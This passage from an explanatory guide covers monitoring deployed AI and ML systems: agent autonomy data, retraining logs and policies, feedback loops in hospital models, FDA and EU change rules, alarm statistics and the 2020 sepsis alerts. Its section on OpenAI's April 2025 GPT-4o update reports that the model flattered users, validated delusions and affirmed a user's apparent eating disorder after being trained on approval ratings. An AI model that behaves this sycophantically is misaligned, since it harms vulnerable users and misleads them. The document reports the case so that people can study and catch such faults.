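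Approval and interruption rates are as hard to interpret as duration. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary, but acknowledges that experienced users may instead be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

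The reasons for interruptions help distinguish these explanations. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, had frozen or was doing too much. In another 7%, users had received enough help to continue by themselves, which isn't a complaint. Claude assigned these reasons, so they need the same checks as any other model's grades. Recording how long a person spends on each approval is also useful, since someone who accepts a 200-line change in two seconds probably hasn't read it.

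Anthropic can see much less of what customers' own agents do. It has no reliable way to link separate requests to its interface into one run, so it studied individual tool calls. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of all the actions studied appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications too, and Anthropic found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% figures are upper limits.

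Customers can link their own requests because they control the trace IDs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines OpenTelemetry data from Claude Code with GitHub activity, and counts everything between two human inputs as one turn. Before comparing run lengths, two companies should check whether both count an approval as an input and whether both include the time the agent spends waiting for one.

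METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That time describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent ran. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. That average could rise even if each run became shorter.

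Run measurements are most informative alongside a measure of success. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Without the success rate, which Claude also estimated, the fall in interventions could equally have meant that staff had stopped checking the work.

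## Reading the record of retraining and other updates

A count of updates is as ambiguous as a count of interventions. Suppose two lenders each use a model to score loan applications. Last year, one retrained its model twelve times and the other made no changes. An overseer who has only those two numbers can't tell which model is safer, because each number has a reassuring explanation and a worrying one.

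| Updates | Possible explanation | Entries that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | The world is changing | Tests in which the old model does worse on recent cases and the new one does better |
| Frequent | Staff keep patching faults | Complaints or incidents before each update, repeated fixes to the same part, rollbacks |
| Rare | The system is stable | Dated checks on recent labelled cases, each with a decision not to retrain |
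| Rare | Nobody is looking | No checks between updates, or alarms that nobody followed up |

To tell these apart, the overseer needs four more fields for each update: the trigger, the reason, the test results and any rollback. The trigger is the event that prompted the update, such as a scheduled date, a drift alarm or a complaint. The reason is what staff concluded was wrong. If the reason field just repeats the trigger ("drift alarm"), probably nobody investigated, and the team may have retrained a model on corrupted data when it should have repaired a data feed.

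A rollback, in which staff restore the previous version, usually means that a fault got past the tests and that somebody noticed it. Fifty updates without a rollback could therefore mean that the tests were excellent or that nobody was monitoring the system after release.

Teams rarely log a decision to leave a system unchanged, but without such entries a stable system and a neglected one have the same record. The record's fields also tend to be stored in different places. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, found that existing tools rarely connect measurements from live use with the history of the model and the people responsible for it.

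### How models age

A model that nobody retrains usually gets worse. Vela, Sharp and colleagues measured this in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), using 32 datasets from weather forecasting, hospital operations, air travel and finance. They tested four standard types of model on each dataset, for a total of 128 combinations, to predict quantities such as flight delays and the next day's temperature.

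For each combination, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some later date. They then calculated

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error just after training

A value of 2 means the model's squared error has doubled. Performance got worse with age in 91% of the combinations, counting both mild and severe cases.

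Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year before its errors grew rapidly, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In some cases the median error hardly changed but the spread of errors widened, so a chart of the median would not have shown that more predictions were badly wrong.

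A weather model trained on three months of data had larger seasonal swings in its error than the same model trained on a full year. A team that retrains on the latest quarter to keep its model current may get one that performs poorly in the other seasons.

Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone can't explain these failures or determine when to retrain. Their comparison of two models on one dataset supports this, since one model failed and the other kept working under the same drift. Their claim that the true causes are in the models, not the data, is harder to accept, because choosing datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted doesn't rule out gradual concept drift. They also tested only models that predict numbers, so the 91% figure doesn't carry over to language models.

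### Choosing when to retrain

The simplest retraining policy is a fixed schedule, such as the first of every month. A team can instead retrain when a measurement crosses a threshold, or when it expects the benefit to exceed the cost.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a schedule with retraining in response to a trigger, using 3,933 simulated runs. In the main tests, a simple linear model classified a stream of 10,000 cases, and the rule that determined the correct answers changed after case 5,000. Each policy was allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. One trigger fired when the error rate over the last 200 cases exceeded 27%. The other used ADWIN, a statistical test that looks for a change in the error rate within a window of recent cases. The table shows accuracy after the change for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings.

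| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Rule switches back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best except when the rule kept switching, where the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. It also did best on real network traffic and loan records with artificial changes added. On the network data, it reached 88.4% after a sudden change, compared with 61.8% for ADWIN.

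The triggers did worse because they used their limited number of retrainings at the wrong times. When retraining was quick, the error threshold reacted to random variation and used up all its retrainings before the real change arrived. Slower retraining prevented some of these false starts, and accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%. ADWIN, by contrast, often missed gradual change altogether. Frequent updates in a log can therefore come from an oversensitive trigger rather than from a change in the world or a fault in the model.

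Slow retraining can also make updates less frequent than scheduled. In one setting, Dasari scheduled a retraining every 500 cases, but each took 520 cases to finish, and a new one couldn't start until the previous one finished. Every other retraining was skipped, so about 10 of the 20 planned retrainings took place. An overseer should compare the planned updates with the completed ones.

These results depend on getting correct answers immediately, because both triggers are based on the error rate. A lender that waits a year for outcomes would have to use drift in the inputs instead, which may have little to do with accuracy. Dasari rejected one fraud dataset because 190 of its 428 input variables had shifted between its two halves, but the model showed no consistent loss of accuracy.

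The choice of retraining policy stopped mattering when the model also adjusted itself slightly after every case. In the main tests, accuracy after the change was then about 77% under every policy, including never retraining. A log with no retraining events may therefore belong to a model that changes after every case. The record for such a system needs to include regular saved copies of the model, because there is no single update to log.

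*Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) is more favourable to drift triggers. On artificial, financial and web-traffic data, a drift-triggered policy came close to the accuracy of daily retraining with a small fraction of the updates. The two papers' results are compatible because Dasari gave every policy the same maximum number of retrainings, while this paper measured how many retrainings a trigger could avoid. On heartbeat recordings, however, the trigger did much worse than daily retraining. The paper attributes this to noise in the recordings and differences between patients, which hid the drift that mattered.

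Neither a schedule nor a drift trigger takes account of what errors cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put both costs into one sum:

total cost = c × R + Σ (e × N × error rate in period t)

Here c is the cost of one retraining, R is the number of retrainings, e is the cost of one error, N is the number of predictions per period, and the sum runs over all periods. Suppose the clothing shop's model makes 10,000 size recommendations a month, and each wrong one costs £20 in returns. Retraining costs £8,000. Each month after a retraining, the error rate rises by one percentage point, which adds £2,000 to the monthly cost of returns.

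| Retrain every | Retraining per year | Extra errors per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | £96,000 | £0 | £96,000 |
| 2 months | £48,000 | £12,000 | £60,000 |
| 3 months | £32,000 | £24,000 | £56,000 |
| 6 months | £16,000 | £60,000 | £76,000 |
| 12 months | £8,000 | £132,000 | £140,000 |

Retraining every three months is cheapest. If each error cost £200 instead, monthly retraining would be cheapest, even though the world would be changing at the same speed. How often a company retrains therefore reflects what it thinks its errors cost. A company that counts only its own losses, not its customers', will retrain too rarely from the customers' point of view. An overseer can ask what figure the company used for e, the cost of each error.

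In practice, next month's error rate is unknown, so Regol and colleagues forecast it from the records of earlier models, often only 10 to 20 of them, and account for the forecast's uncertainty. They report that their method consistently beat existing ones on seven classification datasets, two of them synthetic. They also found that drift detectors recommend retraining far too often when it is expensive.

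### New errors after an update

Retraining also carries risks. Vela and colleagues mention "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses something it had learned earlier, and note that many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have avoided automatic retraining. Even a successful update can introduce errors on cases that the old model handled correctly.

| Cases | Old version | New version |
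|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | Right |
| 6 and 7 | Right | Wrong |
| 8 to 10 | Wrong | Right |
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% |

Accuracy has risen by ten points, but two answers that were right are now wrong. Engineers call these negative flips. If cases 8 to 10 are minor billing questions and cases 6 and 7 are warnings about drug interactions, the update has made the system more dangerous. Staff may also be slow to notice the new errors, because they have learned from experience that the system handles cases like 6 and 7 well.

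The change in overall accuracy after an update reflects only the difference between the number of cases the update fixes and the number it breaks. On 1,000 test cases, an update that fixes 60 and breaks 50 improves accuracy by one percentage point, and so does one that fixes 10 and breaks none. The record of an update should therefore give both counts and list the broken cases so someone can read them.

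With language models, some flips are random variation. In the shop's fixed prompt set, for example, the model gets each of 40 questions right half the time, so about ten will go from right to wrong between two runs even if the model hasn't changed. A team can measure this variation by running the old version twice before it tests the new one.

A team can also list cases that the assistant must get right after every update, such as requests it must refuse, and hold back any update that fails one. Nirujan and colleagues describe release software that automatically holds back a model if it misses a required safety threshold or lacks a verifiable history.

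### When a model changes its own training data

Retraining relies on recent records to show how the world works. Once people act on a model's predictions, the records also show the effects of those actions.

Suppose 40 of every 100 intensive-care patients with a certain blood result would die without extra treatment. A model learns this and flags them. Doctors give them the extra treatment early, and only 10 die. The hospital then retrains the model on its new records, in which patients with that blood result have a 10% risk of death. If the alert threshold is 20%, the new model stops flagging these patients. They no longer get the extra treatment, and deaths rise again.

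Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this process in 2023 with data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two US health systems. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the results.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds one that predicts death | The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
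| A hospital introduces both models at once | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. HealthDay reports that the retraining result is for a fixed sensitivity of 90%, meaning that the model still caught nine in ten of the patients who died. The loss of specificity therefore meant more false alarms. If specificity fell by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, the share of surviving patients with a false alarm would double from 20% to 40%.

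The kidney model could damage the death model because kidney injury often leads to death. Doctors who prevent kidney injury also prevent some deaths, which weakens the link between early signs and death in the records. A hospital could see this effect even in a model it had just built, whose own update log would be empty.

The size of the effect in a real hospital depends on how often doctors follow the predictions and how well the treatment works, which the researchers had to simulate. The mechanism is simple enough to expect wherever predictions change outcomes. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track the individuals predictions affect. For telemetry, that means recording whether a clinician saw each prediction and what they did next. Without those fields, the people who retrain the model can't distinguish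 patients who were never in danger from patients the model helped save.

### Losing the baseline

An update also interrupts the measurements that an operator uses to judge the system. Reference windows for outputs and confidence describe the old version, so the operator has to collect new ones. If staff check 400 answers a week, it takes them more than five weeks to check the 2,200 needed to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93%. At that rate, a team that updates its system every month will not check enough answers from any one version to detect such a fall.

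The problem is worse when outcomes take a long time to appear. A lender that retrains every month and waits a year for defaults is always measuring the accuracy of a model it replaced about eleven months ago. Those results are useful evidence about the lender's methods, but they don't test the version now making decisions.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a slow decline, just as a sliding window can. If a team accepts any update that loses less than half a point of accuracy, twelve updates can lower accuracy by almost six points without failing a comparison. Keeping one old version and a fixed set of labelled cases lets the team compare every new version with the same starting point. The team can also run the old version alongside the new one on live requests for a few weeks, without using the old version's answers, to separate changes in the model from changes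 in the traffic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can pass its tests, please the people who try it and still be harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the more detailed of OpenAI's two explanations of what happened.

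OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. It trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers using several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

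Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new signal, based on users' ratings, probably made the problem worse because such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
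| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The experts hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back the update despite the positive numbers. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

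The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI's trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that learns to earn approval will do well in a test that measures approval, even if its answers are no better. Users also give these ratings immediately after an answer, while the harm from bad advice comes later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

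OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) describes reports that it supported delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT provided. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that this raised mental health concerns.

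OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night, the company edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder (2025), free users got the old version back before paying users did.

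OpenAI mainly promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, improve its trials, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. It promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this update beforehand because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little about them.

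An update log that recorded only test scores would have made this release look sound, because the warning was in the testers' comments. The log also needs to record objections, who overruled them, and why.

### Rules on changing an approved system

OpenAI could decide for itself when to release the GPT-4o update. The maker of an AI medical device in the United States has less freedom, because some changes to an approved device require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Applying each time would make regular retraining slow and expensive.

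A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get approval for certain changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain three things:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects

FDA reviews the plan with the device application. The maker can then make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. National Law Review dates the guidance to December 2024 and its current version to 18 August 2025.

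For example, a company might plan to retrain a chest X-ray model each year on images from new scanners, and to release the result only if it detects at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a specified test set. The plan wouldn't cover releasing a retrained model that detects 93%, or teaching the model to detect a different disease. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new application.

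Such a plan makes the update record much easier for an overseer to interpret. The company files the acceptable reasons, tests and limits before the first update, so it can't choose them afterwards to suit the result.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. If a customer makes the change, the customer may take on the provider's legal duties. Systems that continue to learn after release don't need a new assessment for changes the provider specified in advance.

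The test is hard to apply to ordinary updates. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer with a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, adds attendance records and analyses video, the change is likely to be substantial. CERRE finds several smaller changes less clear:

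- retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift accuracy between demographic groups
- changing the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off, with no new data or code
- replacing the general-purpose model underneath with a newer version

A provider that defines its planned changes broadly in its first assessment avoids repeated assessments but gives regulators less information about what the system will become.

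In June 2026, according to CERRE, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The law firm Arthur Cox lists 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk duties in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, replacing 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed on the new date in May 2026.

Both sets of rules assess one system at a time, but an update to one system can change how another behaves. CERRE describes a hospital where one model estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second system uses that estimate to set the threshold for raising an alarm on the ward afterwards. The maker of the risk model recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Some patients may now move from the high-risk group to the low-risk one, so the ward system requires a larger change in their vital signs before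 it raises an alarm. The ward system's update log is empty because nobody has updated that system. To trace the change, the hospital would need to record the version of the risk model with every alarm decision on the ward.

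## Setting alarms and investigating them

An operator who records these signals still has to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches faults sooner but causes more false alarms.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the clothing shop's assistant has 1,400 conversations a day and correctly offers a refund in 5% of them. A prompt edit then raises the refund rate to 6.5%, which adds 21 wrong refunds a day. The daily rate varies by chance both before and after the edit, so no alarm threshold perfectly separates normal days from days with the faulty prompt.

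| Alarm when the daily rate is above | False alarms per year | Chance of an alarm on each day of the fault | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 15 | 76% | 1.3 days |
| 6.5% | 2 | 47% | 2.1 days |
| 7.0% | 0.2 | 21% | 4.8 days |

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. At £85 per wrong refund, the fault costs about £1,800 a day. If a false alarm takes up £300 of an engineer's time and the shop expects one fault like this a year, the yearly cost is about £6,900 with the lowest threshold, £4,400 with the middle one and £8,700 with the highest. With three a year, the lowest threshold is the cheapest. A fault that could injure someone would justify a low threshold even if almost every alarm were false.

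A threshold that works for one year's data may not work for another's. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It flagged anyone whose predicted risk was above 10%. For every 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than expected from its earlier performance.

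### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the shop tests 200 metrics every day, each with a 1% false alarm rate. When nothing is wrong, it should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day, or 100 in 50 days. If a real fault occurs once every 50 days and the monitor has a 90% chance of detecting it, the shop should expect 0.9 real alarms in the same period.

share of alarms that are real = 0.9 / (100 + 0.9) = 0.9%

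An engineer who spends half an hour on each alarm will work about 56 hours for each fault found. The 1% false alarm rate is how often an alarm goes off when nothing is wrong. The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how often faults occur, so a 1% false alarm rate doesn't mean that chance is 99%.

The same arithmetic applies to models built to raise alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 62% of those cases and correctly gave no alert in 87.6% of the other stays. Only 14.5% of its alerts were correct.

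### Reducing false alarms

The simplest remedy is to put alarms on fewer metrics. A metric that wouldn't change anyone's decision can stay on a chart without an alarm.

Another way to limit false alarms is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of metrics. With 200 metrics and an acceptable rate of 1% per day, each metric gets a rate of 1% / 200 = 0.005%. The chance of any false alarm on a given day is then at most 1%, but each metric has to move further before it triggers an alarm.

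A persistence rule raises an alarm only when a metric stays beyond its threshold for several checks in a row. If a metric crosses its threshold by chance on 1% of days, and the days are independent, the probability that it does so on two given consecutive days is 0.01%.

| Rule | False alarms in 50 days | Chance of detecting the fault | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 metrics at 1% | 100 | 90% on the first day | 0.9% |
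| 10 metrics at 1% | 5 | 90% on the first day, if it affects one of the ten | 15% |
| 200 metrics at 0.005% | 0.5 | 39% on the first day | 44% |
| 200 metrics at 1%, two days in a row | 1 | 81% by the second day | 45% |

The 39% figure assumes the metrics are normally distributed. A fault that lasts has more chances to trigger an alarm, so the last two rules mostly delay detection rather than prevent it. The delay is acceptable for a gradual decline in answer quality, but not for an agent that has started paying the wrong people.

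Persistence rules work less well on metrics that drift slowly up and down, because one high day makes another more likely. Some measures, such as PSI on small samples, vary by chance far more than their usual thresholds allow. An operator should therefore run each rule on several months of old data and count the alarms before relying on the calculated alarm rates.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A threshold applied to each day separately ignores the previous days. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses instead, so a modest change that lasts will eventually trigger an alarm. To detect a rise, the operator calculates

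Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − target − k)

where xₜ is today's measurement and k is an allowance, usually half the rise that the operator wants to detect. The sum can't fall below zero, so a run of good days doesn't build up credit that could hide a later fault. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit, h.

Suppose staff check 100 of the assistant's answers every day and normally find 5 wrong. The shop wants to know if that number rises to 7, so k is 1. It sets h at 10. Each day, S changes by the number of wrong answers minus 6.

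| Day | Wrong answers | Change | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | +1 | 3 |
| 7 | 9 | +3 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | +2 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| 11 | 9 | +3 | 11, alarm |

No single day in the table looks alarming. With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm about once a year and takes about ten days on average to detect a rise from 5 to 7. A rule that raises an alarm whenever staff find 12 or more wrong answers in one day gives a false alarm about every eight months and takes 21 days on average to detect the same rise.

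According to the software company SAS, one of the main ways to choose k and h is by average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. The run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. Prathapan, a researcher at the FDA, has presented a tool that uses this method for medical AI. The user enters an acceptable false alarm rate, and the tool gives the settings and the expected delay in detecting a change of a given size.

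*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends CUSUM for small, gradual drift, because methods that compare windows of data tend to be worse at detecting it.

A CUSUM chart can also account for changes in who is using the system. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* uses details such as a patient's age and sex to predict how likely a medical imaging model is to report a given finding. The chart then adds up evidence that the odds of a positive report have doubled or halved compared with that prediction, so an influx of older patients shouldn't trigger an alarm by itself. This works without knowing the correct diagnoses, but a real outbreak of disease could look the same as a model that reports too many positives.

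### Why daily significance tests mislead

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. Suppose the shop adds newly graded answers to its data every day, then tests everything collected so far at the 5% level. Each test could produce a false alarm, so even if nothing has changed, the probability of at least one is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred, and it keeps rising as long as the tests continue.

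In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) applied an ordinary test to simulated data. The test kept to its 10% error rate when they ran it once, but soon exceeded that rate when they repeated it as data arrived.

They also tried dividing the 10% among the repeated tests. In one version, each test was allowed half the error rate of the previous one, so the tenth was allowed only 0.01% and could detect very little. This kind of correction is stricter than necessary because consecutive tests use nearly the same data, so their errors overlap.

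Sequential tests avoid the problem by controlling the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often the operator checks. The one that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose raises an alarm when

lower bound on live error rate > upper bound on reference error rate + tolerance

The software recalculates the lower bound on the live error rate as graded cases arrive, using a method that keeps the bound valid at the chosen confidence level at every point in time. If the upper bound on the reference error rate is 7% and the tolerance is five points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound rises above 12%. Harmless drift doesn't trigger it. The test needs the correct answers for the graded cases, though they can arrive late.

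In one experiment, researchers trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested it on altered ones, with the alarm's tolerance set at ten points. Shifting the digits within the frame consistently did enough harm to trigger an alarm, although a person would probably find that change the least troublesome. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them didn't consistently do so. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful.

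### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Another kind of sequential test, the conformal martingale, works like a series of bets, as Prinster, Han and colleagues explain in *WATCH* (2025). An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets at fair odds that the data have changed. If they haven't, an alarm set to go off when the gambler reaches £100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off, whatever the betting strategy.

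To place the bets, the software gives each new case a score for how badly the model predicted it, such as the size of the error. It then calculates p, the share of cases so far with a score at least as high. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One simple bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, so a p of 0.1 turns £1 into £1.40 and a p of 0.9 turns it into £0.60. Gains and losses balance on average while nothing has changed. If a fault makes large errors common, p is often small. Fourteen cases in a row with a p of 0.1 would turn £1 into £111 and set off the alarm.

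Prinster and colleagues compared this method with Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests on three datasets with concept drift. The table shows the average number of cases after the change before each method raised an alarm. The methods were first limited to a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, then given a weaker guarantee of at least 20,000 cases on average between false alarms.

| Data | Betting, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | Betting, weaker guarantee | Podkopaev and Ramdas, weaker guarantee |
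|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Betting was more than three times as fast under the strict limit. Under the weaker guarantee, its advantage was much smaller and disappeared on bike rentals.

The standard betting method also reacts to harmless drift, so *WATCH* gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new inputs. In a test on the medical spending data, where the mix of people changed but the model's predictions stayed reliable, only the standard method raised alarms.

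*WATCH* runs a second monitor on the inputs alone. If both monitors react, the likely cause is input drift too severe for the weighting to correct. If only the main monitor reacts, the likely cause is concept drift. The main monitor needs correct answers, so a lender that waits a year to see which loans default would get this diagnosis a year late. Early versions of the paper left out an assumption that its theory requires. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and say the experiments are unaffected.

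If the shop could run such a test on each of its 200 metrics with a 1% limit, it would expect at most two false alarms over the monitor's whole life, instead of two a day.

### The sepsis alerts of 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model, used in many US hospitals, scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis within six hours. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted how many alerts the model would generate as COVID-19 arrived, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

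| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. A chart of alerts per day would not have shown the start of the change, because the count fell slightly in the first week. The share of patients with an alert was already higher that week than in any of the previous eight. This share generally rose at larger hospitals, but the trend was less consistent at smaller ones.

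The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported that alerts had risen to levels that felt untenable, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attribute the decision to false alerts. They write that the pandemic changed the patient population and the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the hospital's committee for clinical AI took the model out of use. One of them chairs that committee.

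Wong and colleagues are more cautious, although the two groups share an author. They didn't measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left a sicker group of patients. That could explain part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts, but not all of it. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have had an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise must come from new patients or higher scores, and we can't tell from the counts how many of those extra alerts were correct.

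The hospital had good reasons to act without knowing. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time, and that many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. The model may also have been of limited value to begin with. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent evaluation in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were right.

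### The order of investigation

After an alarm, it makes sense to start with the checks that are quick and could make the others unnecessary.

1. **Data pipeline.** Look for missing records, duplicates, changed units and new formats. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to a hospital's record system can change the definitions of a model's inputs. Check the monitor too, because a new judge or embedding model can cause a false alarm.
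2. **Version and settings.** Compare the time of the change with the update log, including prompts, tools and any other model that supplies inputs. For a hosted model, run the fixed prompt set.
3. **Traffic mix.** Find out whether different people are using the system or asking for different things. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a celebrity's diagnosis, after which people with few or no symptoms may ask for tests.
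4. **Slices.** Find out whether the change is spread evenly or confined to one language, hospital, device or customer.
5. **Labelled sample.** Get correct answers for recent cases, especially in the slices that changed.

A short calculation can show how much of a change comes from the traffic mix. Suppose 80% of the shop's conversations used to be about sizes and delivery, with a 2% refund rate, and 20% were about returns, with a 17% rate. The overall rate was 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17% = 5%. Now 35% are about returns. If the rate within each group hasn't changed, the overall rate should be 0.65 × 2% + 0.35 × 17% = 7.25%. The new mix would therefore account for an observed rate of 7.3%, but a rate of 10% would need further explanation.

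The labelled sample comes last because it is slow and expensive to collect, but staff should start collecting it early if the possible harm is serious. Labels can also drift. Finlayson and colleagues report that hospitals recorded more sepsis diagnoses when they were reimbursed for sepsis at a different rate from other causes of death. After such a change, a model can appear to miss more cases even if patients' health has not changed.

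When a fault could cause serious harm, staff should limit the damage before they look for the cause. They should save the logs before changing anything, since a restart or rollback may remove the evidence.

### Reading signals together

Combinations of signals narrow down the possible causes. The table lists some common ones, though each can have causes that aren't listed.

| Combination | Likely causes | Next check |
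|---|---|---|
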